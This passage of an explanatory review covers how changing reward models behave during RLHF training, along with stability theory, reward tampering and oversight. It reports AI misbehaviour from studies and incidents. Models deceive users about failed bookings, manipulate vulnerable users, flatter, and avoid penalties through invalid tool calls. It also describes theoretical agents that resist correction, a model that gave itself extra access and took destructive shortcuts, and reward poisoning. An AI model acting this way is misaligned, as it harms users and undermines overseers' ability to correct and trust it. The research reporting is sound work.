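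Developers also have to decide when to revise the rubric. EvoRS checks it on a fixed schedule, every five steps, while Li and colleagues suggest responding to signs of failure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them.

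In all four main runs, the gap tracked the stronger judges' rubric scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With a weak training judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the training reward kept rising. But the gap shows only whether the policy is still learning to follow the current rubric, so it would not reveal that the rubric omits something important.

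## When does a moving reward make training unstable?

A changing reward can make training oscillate or collapse if the policy moves too far between reward model updates, or if other parts of the training system still depend on the old reward. Studies disagree about how often to update the reward model, which may be largely because they differ in whether each update adds new information and whether the training algorithm uses a value model.

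### Overshooting the best response

In the earlier example about response length, people like 200 words best, and a refitted linear reward model has a slope of 2(2 − x) when responses centre on x hundred words. Suppose developers refit the reward model every round, and the policy then moves by η times the slope, where η is the amount of policy training per refresh:

next x = x + 2η(2 − x)

Subtracting 2 from both sides gives

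next x − 2 = (1 − 2η)(x − 2)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the best length by 1 − 2η.

| η | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 5.375 |

The policy converges on 200 words if η is between 0 and 1, although above 0.5 it overshoots on the way. At exactly 1 it alternates between 100 and 300 words forever, and beyond 1 every swing is larger than the last. (A real policy can't write a negative number of words, so it would stop at empty responses.)

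Every refit in the table gives the right direction for the responses the policy is writing at that moment. Training becomes unstable because the policy follows that direction for too long. Replacing one refresh at η = 1.25 with five at η = 0.25 would bring the policy within about three words of the best length, with the same total amount of policy training. The example favours frequent refreshes, but it leaves out noisy labels, delays and the value model.

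### When repeated retraining converges

Performative prediction, mentioned earlier, also occurs outside RLHF. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge more interest, which makes default more likely and changes the data for the bank's next model. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions. They make three assumptions:

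- Changing the model's weights by one unit shifts the data by at most ε. In RLHF, this is the earlier assumption that similar reward models produce policies with similar responses.
- Changing the weights or the data by one unit changes the gradient of the training loss by at most L.
- The loss is shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere, so it has a single clear minimum.

Retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/γ. If this number is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a model that further retraining doesn't change. If it is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. A flatter loss surface makes convergence harder because a small change in the data can move the minimum a long way. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions doesn't hold or if εL/γ is 1 or more.

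The framework also requires a given model to produce the same data each time it is used. A policy that restarts from the same point each round roughly meets this requirement. The policy in the table doesn't, because it starts each round where it last stopped. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to it.

If the policy instead restarts at 100 words every round, each refit multiplies any error in the slope by −2η, so training is stable only if η is below 0.5. At η = 0.25, the lengths are 150, 125 and 137.5 words, and they converge on about 133. At η = 0.75, they are 250, 25 and 362.5 words, and the swings keep growing. The stable case still ends well short of the 200 words people prefer, because each round includes too little training to get there.

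*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges on the model with the highest error when each model is tested on the data it produces.

Smaller updates to the reward model may not help either. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that if εL/γ is 1 or more, retraining by gradient steps can fail to converge at any step size. Smaller steps can prevent overshooting, but not a feedback loop in which every update shifts the data further in the same direction.

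The assumption about curvature is also unrealistic for RLHF. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that it excludes logarithmic losses, which include the Bradley-Terry penalty. They prove a different result that assumes nothing about how the data depend on the model. It applies to low-regret learning methods, whose average error over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. For these methods, a random mixture of all the successive models is stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data those models produced.

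One way to steady training is to fit each new model to all the data so far. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 if it predicts less. If each new model fits only the latest outcome, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it predicts the average of all past outcomes instead, the predictions settle near 0.5. After a first guess of 0, they are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on. Keeping old comparisons may therefore steady a reward model as well as give it more data.

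The new result also covers data that depend on the whole history of models, as when a policy continues from one round to the next. But it applies only to the mixture, so the latest reward model could still be unstable on its own. There is no general proof that large neural networks have low regret, and a stable reward model does not guarantee a good policy.

### Value models and shifted scores

Many training algorithms compare each response's score with a value model's prediction and make the response more likely if it scores higher than predicted. Suppose three responses score 1, 2 and 3, and the value model predicts 2. The differences are −1, 0 and 1, so training makes the worst response less likely and the best more likely. An updated reward model then adds 10 to every score without changing the ranking. The value model still predicts 2, so the differences become 9, 10 and 11. Until the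 value model adjusts, training makes even the worst response more likely.

This is why Ackermann and colleagues reset the value model at each refresh, along with the optimiser, which stores running averages of past gradients. But a new value model predicts poorly at first, and in their experiments its error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 responses. That is a fifth of a 100,000-response stage but most of a 25,000-response one.

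These resets barely changed the win rate when the reward model stayed frozen. The researchers did not report testing a new reward model with the old value model, so it is unclear how much harm the resets prevent.

Group-normalised methods such as GRPO avoid this problem because they have no value model. The table shows the advantages of three responses under different versions of a reward model.

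| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 11, 12, 13 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 10, 20, 30 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 1, 2.9, 3 | −1.41, 0.65, 0.76 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

Multiplying every score by the same positive number has no more effect than adding a constant. But if the new version of the reward model scores the second response above the first, the policy starts to favour the second. If the ranking then reverses, training pushes the policy back towards the first.

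Asghari and colleagues also train without a value model. Their policy learns from pairs of responses, using the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other, minus one half. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, this depends only on the difference between the two scores.

They report that earlier algorithms of this kind still collapsed after a certain number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but led to a worse policy. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. For example, if the probability is 80%, the signals for the two responses are +0.3 and −0.3. A nudge of 0.05 changes them to +0.35 and −0.25, so training reinforces good responses slightly more than it suppresses bad ones. This may help because making one response less likely makes all others more likely, including nonsense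 that the policy has never tried. The nudge changes the policy's update and not the reward model's, so the moving reward was probably not the only cause of the collapse.

### Scores from different versions

To save time, developers can generate, score and train on responses in parallel. If the reward model is updated during this process, different versions may score responses to the same prompt. Suppose three responses should score 1, 2 and 3, but a new version, which adds 10 to every score, scores only the first. The scores become 11, 2 and 3, and normalisation gives the worst response the highest advantage, 1.41. Scoring all responses to a prompt with the same version prevents this.

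At each training step, Wang and colleagues update the online version of MetaRM, their reward model for written explanations, and then use it to score all the explanations that have no human critique. The comparison with human critiques can run while the policy is still generating, which shortens a training step for a 7-billion-parameter policy from 289 seconds to 196.

Reusing old data creates a similar problem. *HarnessX* (2026), a system that trains an AI agent along with the software around it, stores attempts from several versions of both and deletes the oldest first. If the store holds 1,000 attempts and each round adds 250, none is more than about four rounds old. The system also saves the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens when it made each attempt, so training can account for later changes in the policy. In RLHF, saved probabilities would not correct an outdated reward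 score, so developers would need to score the old responses again.

Even if the same version of the reward model scores every response, that version may be out of date. In the length example, suppose the policy continues from round to round but always uses the slope from one round earlier. The highest stable value of η then falls from 1 to 0.5. At η = 0.75, which was stable with up-to-date slopes, the lengths become 250, 400, 325 and 25 words, and the swings keep growing.

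### How often to refresh

In a summarisation experiment, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 responses. Longer intervals produced higher final gold scores, and also higher scores at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. An interval of 10,000 did much worse. Shorter intervals did better early on, so they may suit a developer who can only do a short run. Each setting used a single random seed.

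Repeated refreshes at the longest interval did not destabilise training. The win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

Methods that update the reward at every step seem to contradict the finding about intervals, but they differ in other ways.

| Study | New information at each update | Value model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | None, only reweighted old comparisons | Reset at each refresh | Longer intervals did better |
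| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated preferences between new responses | None | Updating after every 64 comparisons beat refreshing after every 25,600 |
| Wang and colleagues (MetaRM) | Comparisons of new explanations with human critiques | None | Updating at every step beat freezing |
| Ding and colleagues (EvoRubrics) | Scores for new answers, with expert rubrics as an anchor | None | Updating at every step beat freezing |

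Ackermann and colleagues' refreshes added no new labels and hardly changed the weights on the old ones, so refreshing more often brought little benefit but repeatedly disrupted the value model. The other methods gain information from every update and have no value model to disrupt. Testing several refresh intervals with a group-normalised algorithm and fresh labels would show whether this explains the difference.

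Asghari and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate frequency either, because only their periodic version restarted both models at each refresh.

The size of each update matters as well as the frequency. Wang and colleagues tested a version of MetaRM that updated at every step but with twice the learning rate and two passes through each batch. The resulting 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 54.1% on seven tests, compared with 54.9% for a frozen MetaRM and 55.5% for the normal online version. They conclude that adapting too quickly destabilises training, though the differences are small. One possible reason is that a reward model that fits each small batch closely also learns that batch's accidental patterns.

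There is no obvious rule for how fast the reward should learn relative to the policy. Ding and colleagues set their rubric writer's learning rate to a quarter of the policy's, while Wang and colleagues set MetaRM's to five times the policy's. The models learn from different kinds of loss, so these ratios are not directly comparable.

Stable updates, like those that kept Cooper's accuracy steady on a fixed benchmark, do not guarantee that a reward stays useful. In longer runs with human critiques and MetaRM, Wang and colleagues saw responses become extremely long as the policy repeated the same critique. The reward for explanations rose while the reward for correct choices fell. To fix this, they changed the instructions for comparing critiques so that the judge checked for repetition first. More frequent updates would not have solved the problem if the comparison itself rewarded repetition.

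### Waiting for a signal

Developers can also refresh the reward when training results suggest it is needed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first studied an 8-billion-parameter model that alternated between training as a policy and training as a rubric writer, in phases of fixed length. Up to step 800, between 27% and 32% of prompts produced responses with identical scores, which give the policy nothing to learn from. By step 1,000, the share was 44%. The model's average on five tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

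Identical scores can mean that the rubric missed real differences or that the responses are nearly the same. To tell which, Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, measures how much the responses vary in wording and meaning. It saves the prompt for training the rubric writer if they vary and skips it if they don't, since a better rubric would have little to distinguish.

RACE switches to rubric training when too many prompts have uniformly high scores over several batches, and switches back when the rubric writer stops improving. It had the best average of the methods tested and beat the strongest fixed schedule on all eight tasks. But it also changes which prompts the policy learns from and how the rubric writer is rewarded, so better timing may account for only part of the gain. The timing also doesn't depend only on prompt scores and the rubric writer's progress, because RACE adjusts the switching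 thresholds to bring phases closer to a target length.

### Forgetting and returning exploits

Updating the reward model can also bring back an old exploit, just as deleting a rubric criterion can. Once a reward model penalises padding, the policy stops padding, so the next set of comparisons contains almost no padded answers. A reward model trained only on that set may stop penalising padding.

*VisExMEM* (2026) shows how later training can erode a learned evaluator's earlier skills. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter evaluator in stages, with or without replay, which means mixing in examples from earlier stages. In the final stage, its average score on five benchmarks fell from 70.7 to 68.2 without replay but rose from 69.0 to 73.3 with it. Replay had slightly hurt performance in the previous stage, so the two versions entered the final stage with different weights. No policy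 was training against the evaluator, so the experiment shows forgetting but not the return of an exploit.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) examines Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model predicts the long-term reward of each action. Replaying past experience from a small store led to high and unstable forgetting, while medium-sized stores gave the best performance. Training too often or too rarely also made forgetting erratic. The model learned from targets supplied by a slowly updated copy of itself. Updating the copy too fast made the targets less stable, and updating it too slowly prevented useful learning. Updating a reward model may involve a similar trade-off, although its labels usually come from people or checks instead of its own predictions.

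Replay also preserves any mistakes in the old labels. RACE saves pairs of responses with their scores from an earlier rubric, and penalises the rubric writer if a new rubric reverses their order. This discourages sudden changes in what the policy is rewarded for. But if the earlier rubric scored an exploit above an honest answer, the rubric writer loses reward for correcting the mistake. Replaying old human comparisons is less risky because their labels don't depend on any earlier version of the reward.

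## Can a policy influence what it will later be rewarded for?

When a reward model learns from a policy's responses, the policy affects what it will later be rewarded for. In the cases developers have reported, this seems to have been accidental. An ordinary training update gives a policy no credit for raising its future rewards, but it can get such credit when developers choose between model versions by their later results or train on conversations in which the user's views change. Support for the idea that a policy might deliberately steer its next reward model is mainly theoretical.

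### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. They call the learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change. They call it unriggable if the agent's behaviour doesn't change, on average, which reward function it learns. In symbols, h is a complete record of the agent's actions and observations, and R(h) is the average reward function that the process infers from that record. The process is unriggable if

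Σ P(h | policy) × R(h)

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. The table shows how likely the child is to hear "banker".

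| What the parents will say | Asking the mother | Asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer, "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Separate answers, each equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, the child learns the same thing whichever one it asks. If their answers are independent, the choice of parent can change the answer, but the child cannot predict how. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

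An agent may even accept a loss to get an easier goal. Suppose asking the mother loses the agent one point whichever career is right. Asking her is then worth 9 points by the banker's standard and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father is worth 10 and 1, so the father is the better choice by both standards. But an agent that maximises whatever reward it ends up with compares 9 points as a banker with 1 point as a doctor, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind, and that any riggable process can lead to one if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

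Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent must win as white or as black. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without changing which side it will play. The goals remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. The researchers prove that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour. But that counterpart may need strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

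The researchers also trained simple agents in a small grid world. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It left the question undecided and took the banker's prize, which it valued at 4.9 points on average, although its true reward was −0.1.

In RLHF, a refresh is riggable if different policies would lead, on average, to different reward models. This condition is easy to meet. As described earlier, a policy whose outputs are almost all exploits makes its own correction less likely. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. But a process can be riggable without the policy taking advantage of it. The agents in their theorems know how their actions affect the reward they will learn and plan accordingly, which standard RLHF does not train a policy to do.

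### Tampering with feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as changing the process that produces a reward, as distinct from exploiting a flaw in the reward. In one form, feedback tampering, the agent influences how people train or update its reward function.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also set the rewards itself by reaching two switches. Its behaviour depends on how it plans.

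| What the agent maximises | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive at each step | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| The current reward function, taking into account that a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| The current reward function, planning as if it will never change | Leaves the switches alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |

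An agent that protects its current goal therefore resists correction, while one that ignores possible changes accepts it. Policy training between refreshes most resembles planning as if the reward will never change, because it uses the current reward model's scores and takes no account of the next version. (R2M, which feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model, adds a more direct route by which a policy can affect its own score.)

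These results are theoretical and depend on assumptions, for example that changing the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. The method can prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper under those assumptions, but it cannot prove that an incentive exists.

### Changing what people want

A policy can also affect its later rewards by changing the people who judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he comes to believe them and wants more. Bob's original self values each showing at −100 points, and his changed self values it at +100.

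If the system is scored by Bob's views at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories earns a total of −100 points after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore gains by changing his views, even though he objected at the start.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial views prevents this, much as a frozen reward model would. But if Bob already believed conspiracy theories when developers recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him. If he later lost interest, the highest-scoring policy would be to revive it. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not solve this problem, because a person whose views the system has locked in may express the same preference again. Both freezing and updating the reward can therefore lead to unwanted influence.

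Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to an approach that scores a whole interaction by the person's views at the end. In RLHF, a rater judges a response after reading it, so the response can earn approval by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. These tactics can raise the system's reward even if it plans only one step ahead.

Planning less far ahead does not remove every incentive to influence users. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now and damages trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, including a person's initial, current and final views. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Their examples assume how preferences change and do not measure how much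 real chatbots change people.

### When does training reward this kind of influence?

Suppose a response scores slightly below average today but would lead raters to favour similar responses in the next round. Today's policy update still makes that response less likely, because it doesn't use the next reward model's scores. This is also true in co-training, where each policy update treats the current scores as fixed numbers. The policy can still change the next reward model, but only as a side effect.

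Other parts of the training system can remove this protection. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learning algorithm would not discover it. The paper tests this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses between taking a reward now and investing in the next step. The table shows the learner's reward at each step.

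| Previous choice | Takes now | Invests now |
|---|---|---|
| Took | −0.5 | −1 |
| Invested | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking always earns half a point more than investing at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that always takes averages −0.5, and one that always invests averages 0. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so a learner that behaves as intended will take.

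Learners trained with ordinary updates almost never invested. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, learners often invested, even though their own updates still counted only immediate rewards. Learners that had invested earlier were collecting the benefits by the time of selection, so they were more likely to be copied.

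One algorithm, Q-learning, learned to invest even without selection. Three of its five runs continued to invest about 80% to 90% of the time. The learner rarely changed its choice, so when it invested, it had usually invested the time before too. The algorithm then credited the current choice with a reward that the previous choice had produced.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Population-based training made the recommender's click predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. It increased this change only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced it among less accurate ones.

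Companies select in a similar way when they test several model versions on users and build on the most successful one. If they judge versions by ratings or return visits after users have had time to change, they may favour a version that has changed its users. This is an inference from very small experiments by Krueger and colleagues, who did not test language models.

A policy could also influence its later rewards by reasoning about its training. If it knew that comparisons of its answers would train the next reward model, it might choose answers that led that model to keep rewarding what it already did well. Training would discourage this if those answers scored lower under the current reward model, but would do little if they scored just as well. This argument extends the theories of Armstrong and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues to language models, but neither paper tested language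 models.

### Accidental feedback loops

A policy's past responses can shape its later training even if nothing in the system rewards it for planning ahead. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to give higher scores to responses containing those words. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the others.

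The habit spread to responses written without the Nerdy personality. Developers also reused model-written responses as example answers in later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Accidental and strategic influence can produce similar responses, but a strategic policy would have a reason to behave differently if it believed that nobody would train on its responses. A policy with an accidental habit of mentioning goblins would mention them either way.

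### Training on live user feedback

Training on users' reactions makes a policy's behaviour affect its next reward more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting policies on real users.

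With the strongest weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when the user had given no sign of leaving. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy had learned to say goodbye more often, although goodbyes were only correlated with user satisfaction and didn't cause it.

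Retraining the reward model on the new conversations might correct this mistake if users ignored the unwanted goodbyes. But if the goodbyes lead users to leave early, those users give no further reactions, so the next reward model has less evidence of what they would have liked instead.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its policy much more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trained Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, on which suggestions users accepted. Then, in March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described a similar system for the coding model Composer. The system turns users' responses into rewards, trains and tests a new version, and can release one every five hours. In A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users, edits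 stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. Cursor's system originally discarded any attempt in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but a simple mechanism could produce it. Suppose Composer makes valid requests 80% of the time on a hard task and usually fails, and each round of negative rewards halves the odds of a valid request relative to an invalid one. Invalid requests then rise from 20% to 33% and then 50%, even though no update rewards them. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these attempts and giving them negative rewards.

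Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The company noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward. In both cases, the policy's actions determined whether it was penalized, which is a simple form of influence over feedback.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training, because real users notice when a model fails to help them. This check works best when users can see the failure, as they often can with code, and less well when a response misleads them or changes what they want.

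### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, described earlier, shows how user feedback can mislead both training and testing. The company's standard test results looked good, and users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. It completed the release on 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions two days later to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

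Lambert suggests that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to improve, so the new user-feedback signal may have overpowered the main reward. OpenAI says, more cautiously, that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

Retention may also have influenced which version of ChatGPT OpenAI released. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation that said managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, citing the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. Choosing a version by return rates resembles the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments because it can reward effects that build up over several conversations.

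But this evidence does not show that GPT-4o learned to change users to earn more reward later. Sycophantic responses could earn good ratings immediately, which is enough to explain the behaviour. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. By Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, that change could expose flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward a model for making users easier to satisfy.

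### Manipulation in simulated conversations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback can lead a model to manipulate people. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already received safety training. In each round, they had it talk with users simulated by other language models, then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, without using a separate reward model.

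Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. The simulated users could not see the error, so they had no reason to object. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later rated the conversation by how their decision had turned out. The researchers had programmed the harmful choice to feel good at first, a setup they acknowledge is unrealistic. The model learned to encourage that choice, so training had rewarded it for changing what users did and how they then rated it.

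They also tested a more plausible case, in which only some users reward harmful advice. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving most other users appropriate advice. The model's average behaviour could therefore look acceptable while a small group received dangerous advice.

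These experiments are the strongest evidence here that training can teach a language model to influence the source of its reward. But the model did so within a conversation, where the final rating could directly reward it. Williams and colleagues did not test whether the model would give up a good rating in one round to make users easier to please in the next. When they gave trained models a private space to reason, some of the reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation, but more often it justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded.

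The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

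## How can people oversee a reward that changes?

When a reward model changes during training, people can no longer judge progress from its scores alone, and their approval of one version may not apply to later ones. Freezing the reward model avoids both problems but leaves its known errors in place. Researchers have tested some safeguards, mainly rescoring old cases and using evaluators that never supply the reward, but each misses some failures. Other safeguards are recommendations or company commitments without published tests.

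### Better policy or more lenient scorer?

Suppose developers train policy A with one version of a reward model, update the reward model, and continue training until they have policy B. They then use both versions of the reward model to score both policies' responses to the same prompts.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Policy B | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The training curve rises from 5 to 7.5 because it shows each policy's score from the reward model version in use at the time. Most of that rise comes from the refresh, which added 2 points to policy A's score even though the policy's responses stayed the same.

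Subtracting 2 points from the second column gives policy A the same score under both versions. Policy B then scores half a point higher than policy A under the new version and half a point lower under the old one. The update may have corrected a mistake, or policy B may be exploiting a new flaw. Finding out which requires evidence from outside both reward models.

In each run, Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key that their frozen judge was not given. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so leniency could not explain the improvement. For tasks without an answer key, people need some other independent measure.

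### Small changes add up

Suppose people approve a reward model that passes or fails responses, and each later version agrees with the one before it on 99% of cases. If the changes fall on random cases, then after 49 updates the model will disagree with the approved one on about 31% of cases. If every change affects a new case, they will disagree on 49%.

A safety criterion can lose its effect in the same way. Suppose dangerous advice earns one extra point for helpfulness and loses four for safety, and each update reduces the safety penalty by 3%. No single update looks alarming, but after 46 updates the penalty falls below one point and training begins to favour the dangerous advice.

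A criterion can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. When a penalty works, the policy stops producing the responses it penalizes, and the reward model loses the examples it needs to maintain the penalty, as with padding and irrelevant code earlier. The policy's average score doesn't reveal this change because almost every response still passes.

### Labels that nobody checked

Frequent updates also give bad data more chances to enter. Suppose an attacker adds 200 falsely labelled comparisons to a dataset of 100,000, each favouring a response that recommends a certain company. If only 50 genuine comparisons involve that recommendation, the attacker has supplied 80% of the evidence about it but only 0.2% of the data. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary cases would hardly change.

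In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it has measures against most data poisoning but cannot definitively rule it out. It also reports a technical error that let the reward code read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, affecting some computer-use, office and science tasks. Anthropic generally avoids training on this reasoning, partly because doing so could make later safety tests less reliable. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is unsure how much the error changed the final Mythos Preview model, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

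### The risk of leaving errors in place

A frozen reward protects against new errors of this kind, but it repeats its old ones at every training step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes computer-use tasks that accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials. The model's reward hacking spread to tasks outside that training set. Anthropic reviewed all its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from later runs. If a rule had barred changes to approved rewards, Anthropic would have had to train the next model on the faulty tasks too.

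Some errors become visible only after people start using a model. During internal trials of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that it sometimes gave itself extra access or took destructive shortcuts. The most worrying cases came from complex real work, not from the company's tests. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for finishing the work, so the model could not gain by hiding the behaviour better. Even a careful review before training could have missed the need for the new tasks.

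Delay can also let a problem carry over into later models. After the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, but was not especially alarmed. It traced the habit to a reward signal only after GPT-5.4, too late to keep it out of GPT-5.5.

Goblins did little harm, but other uncorrected rewards could do more. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on many real training tasks that it could cheat on. It learned to cheat during training, and the problem generalised. They think a real training run could plausibly go this way without serious efforts to find and prevent reward hacking.

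### Rescoring old cases

Developers can find out what an update changed by giving both versions of a judge the same stored responses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. In their setup, Jev's verdict stands if Jev is at least 93% confident, and a stronger judge can review the rest. The main danger is that Jev confidently passes a harmful response, because the stronger judge would not review it.

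The researchers rescored 4,324 items for 14 US cents when Jev's provider released a new version. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. In one dataset, the old version had confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and the new version passed 29. The high agreement therefore partly reflected a blind spot that survived the update, and human labels were needed to reveal it.

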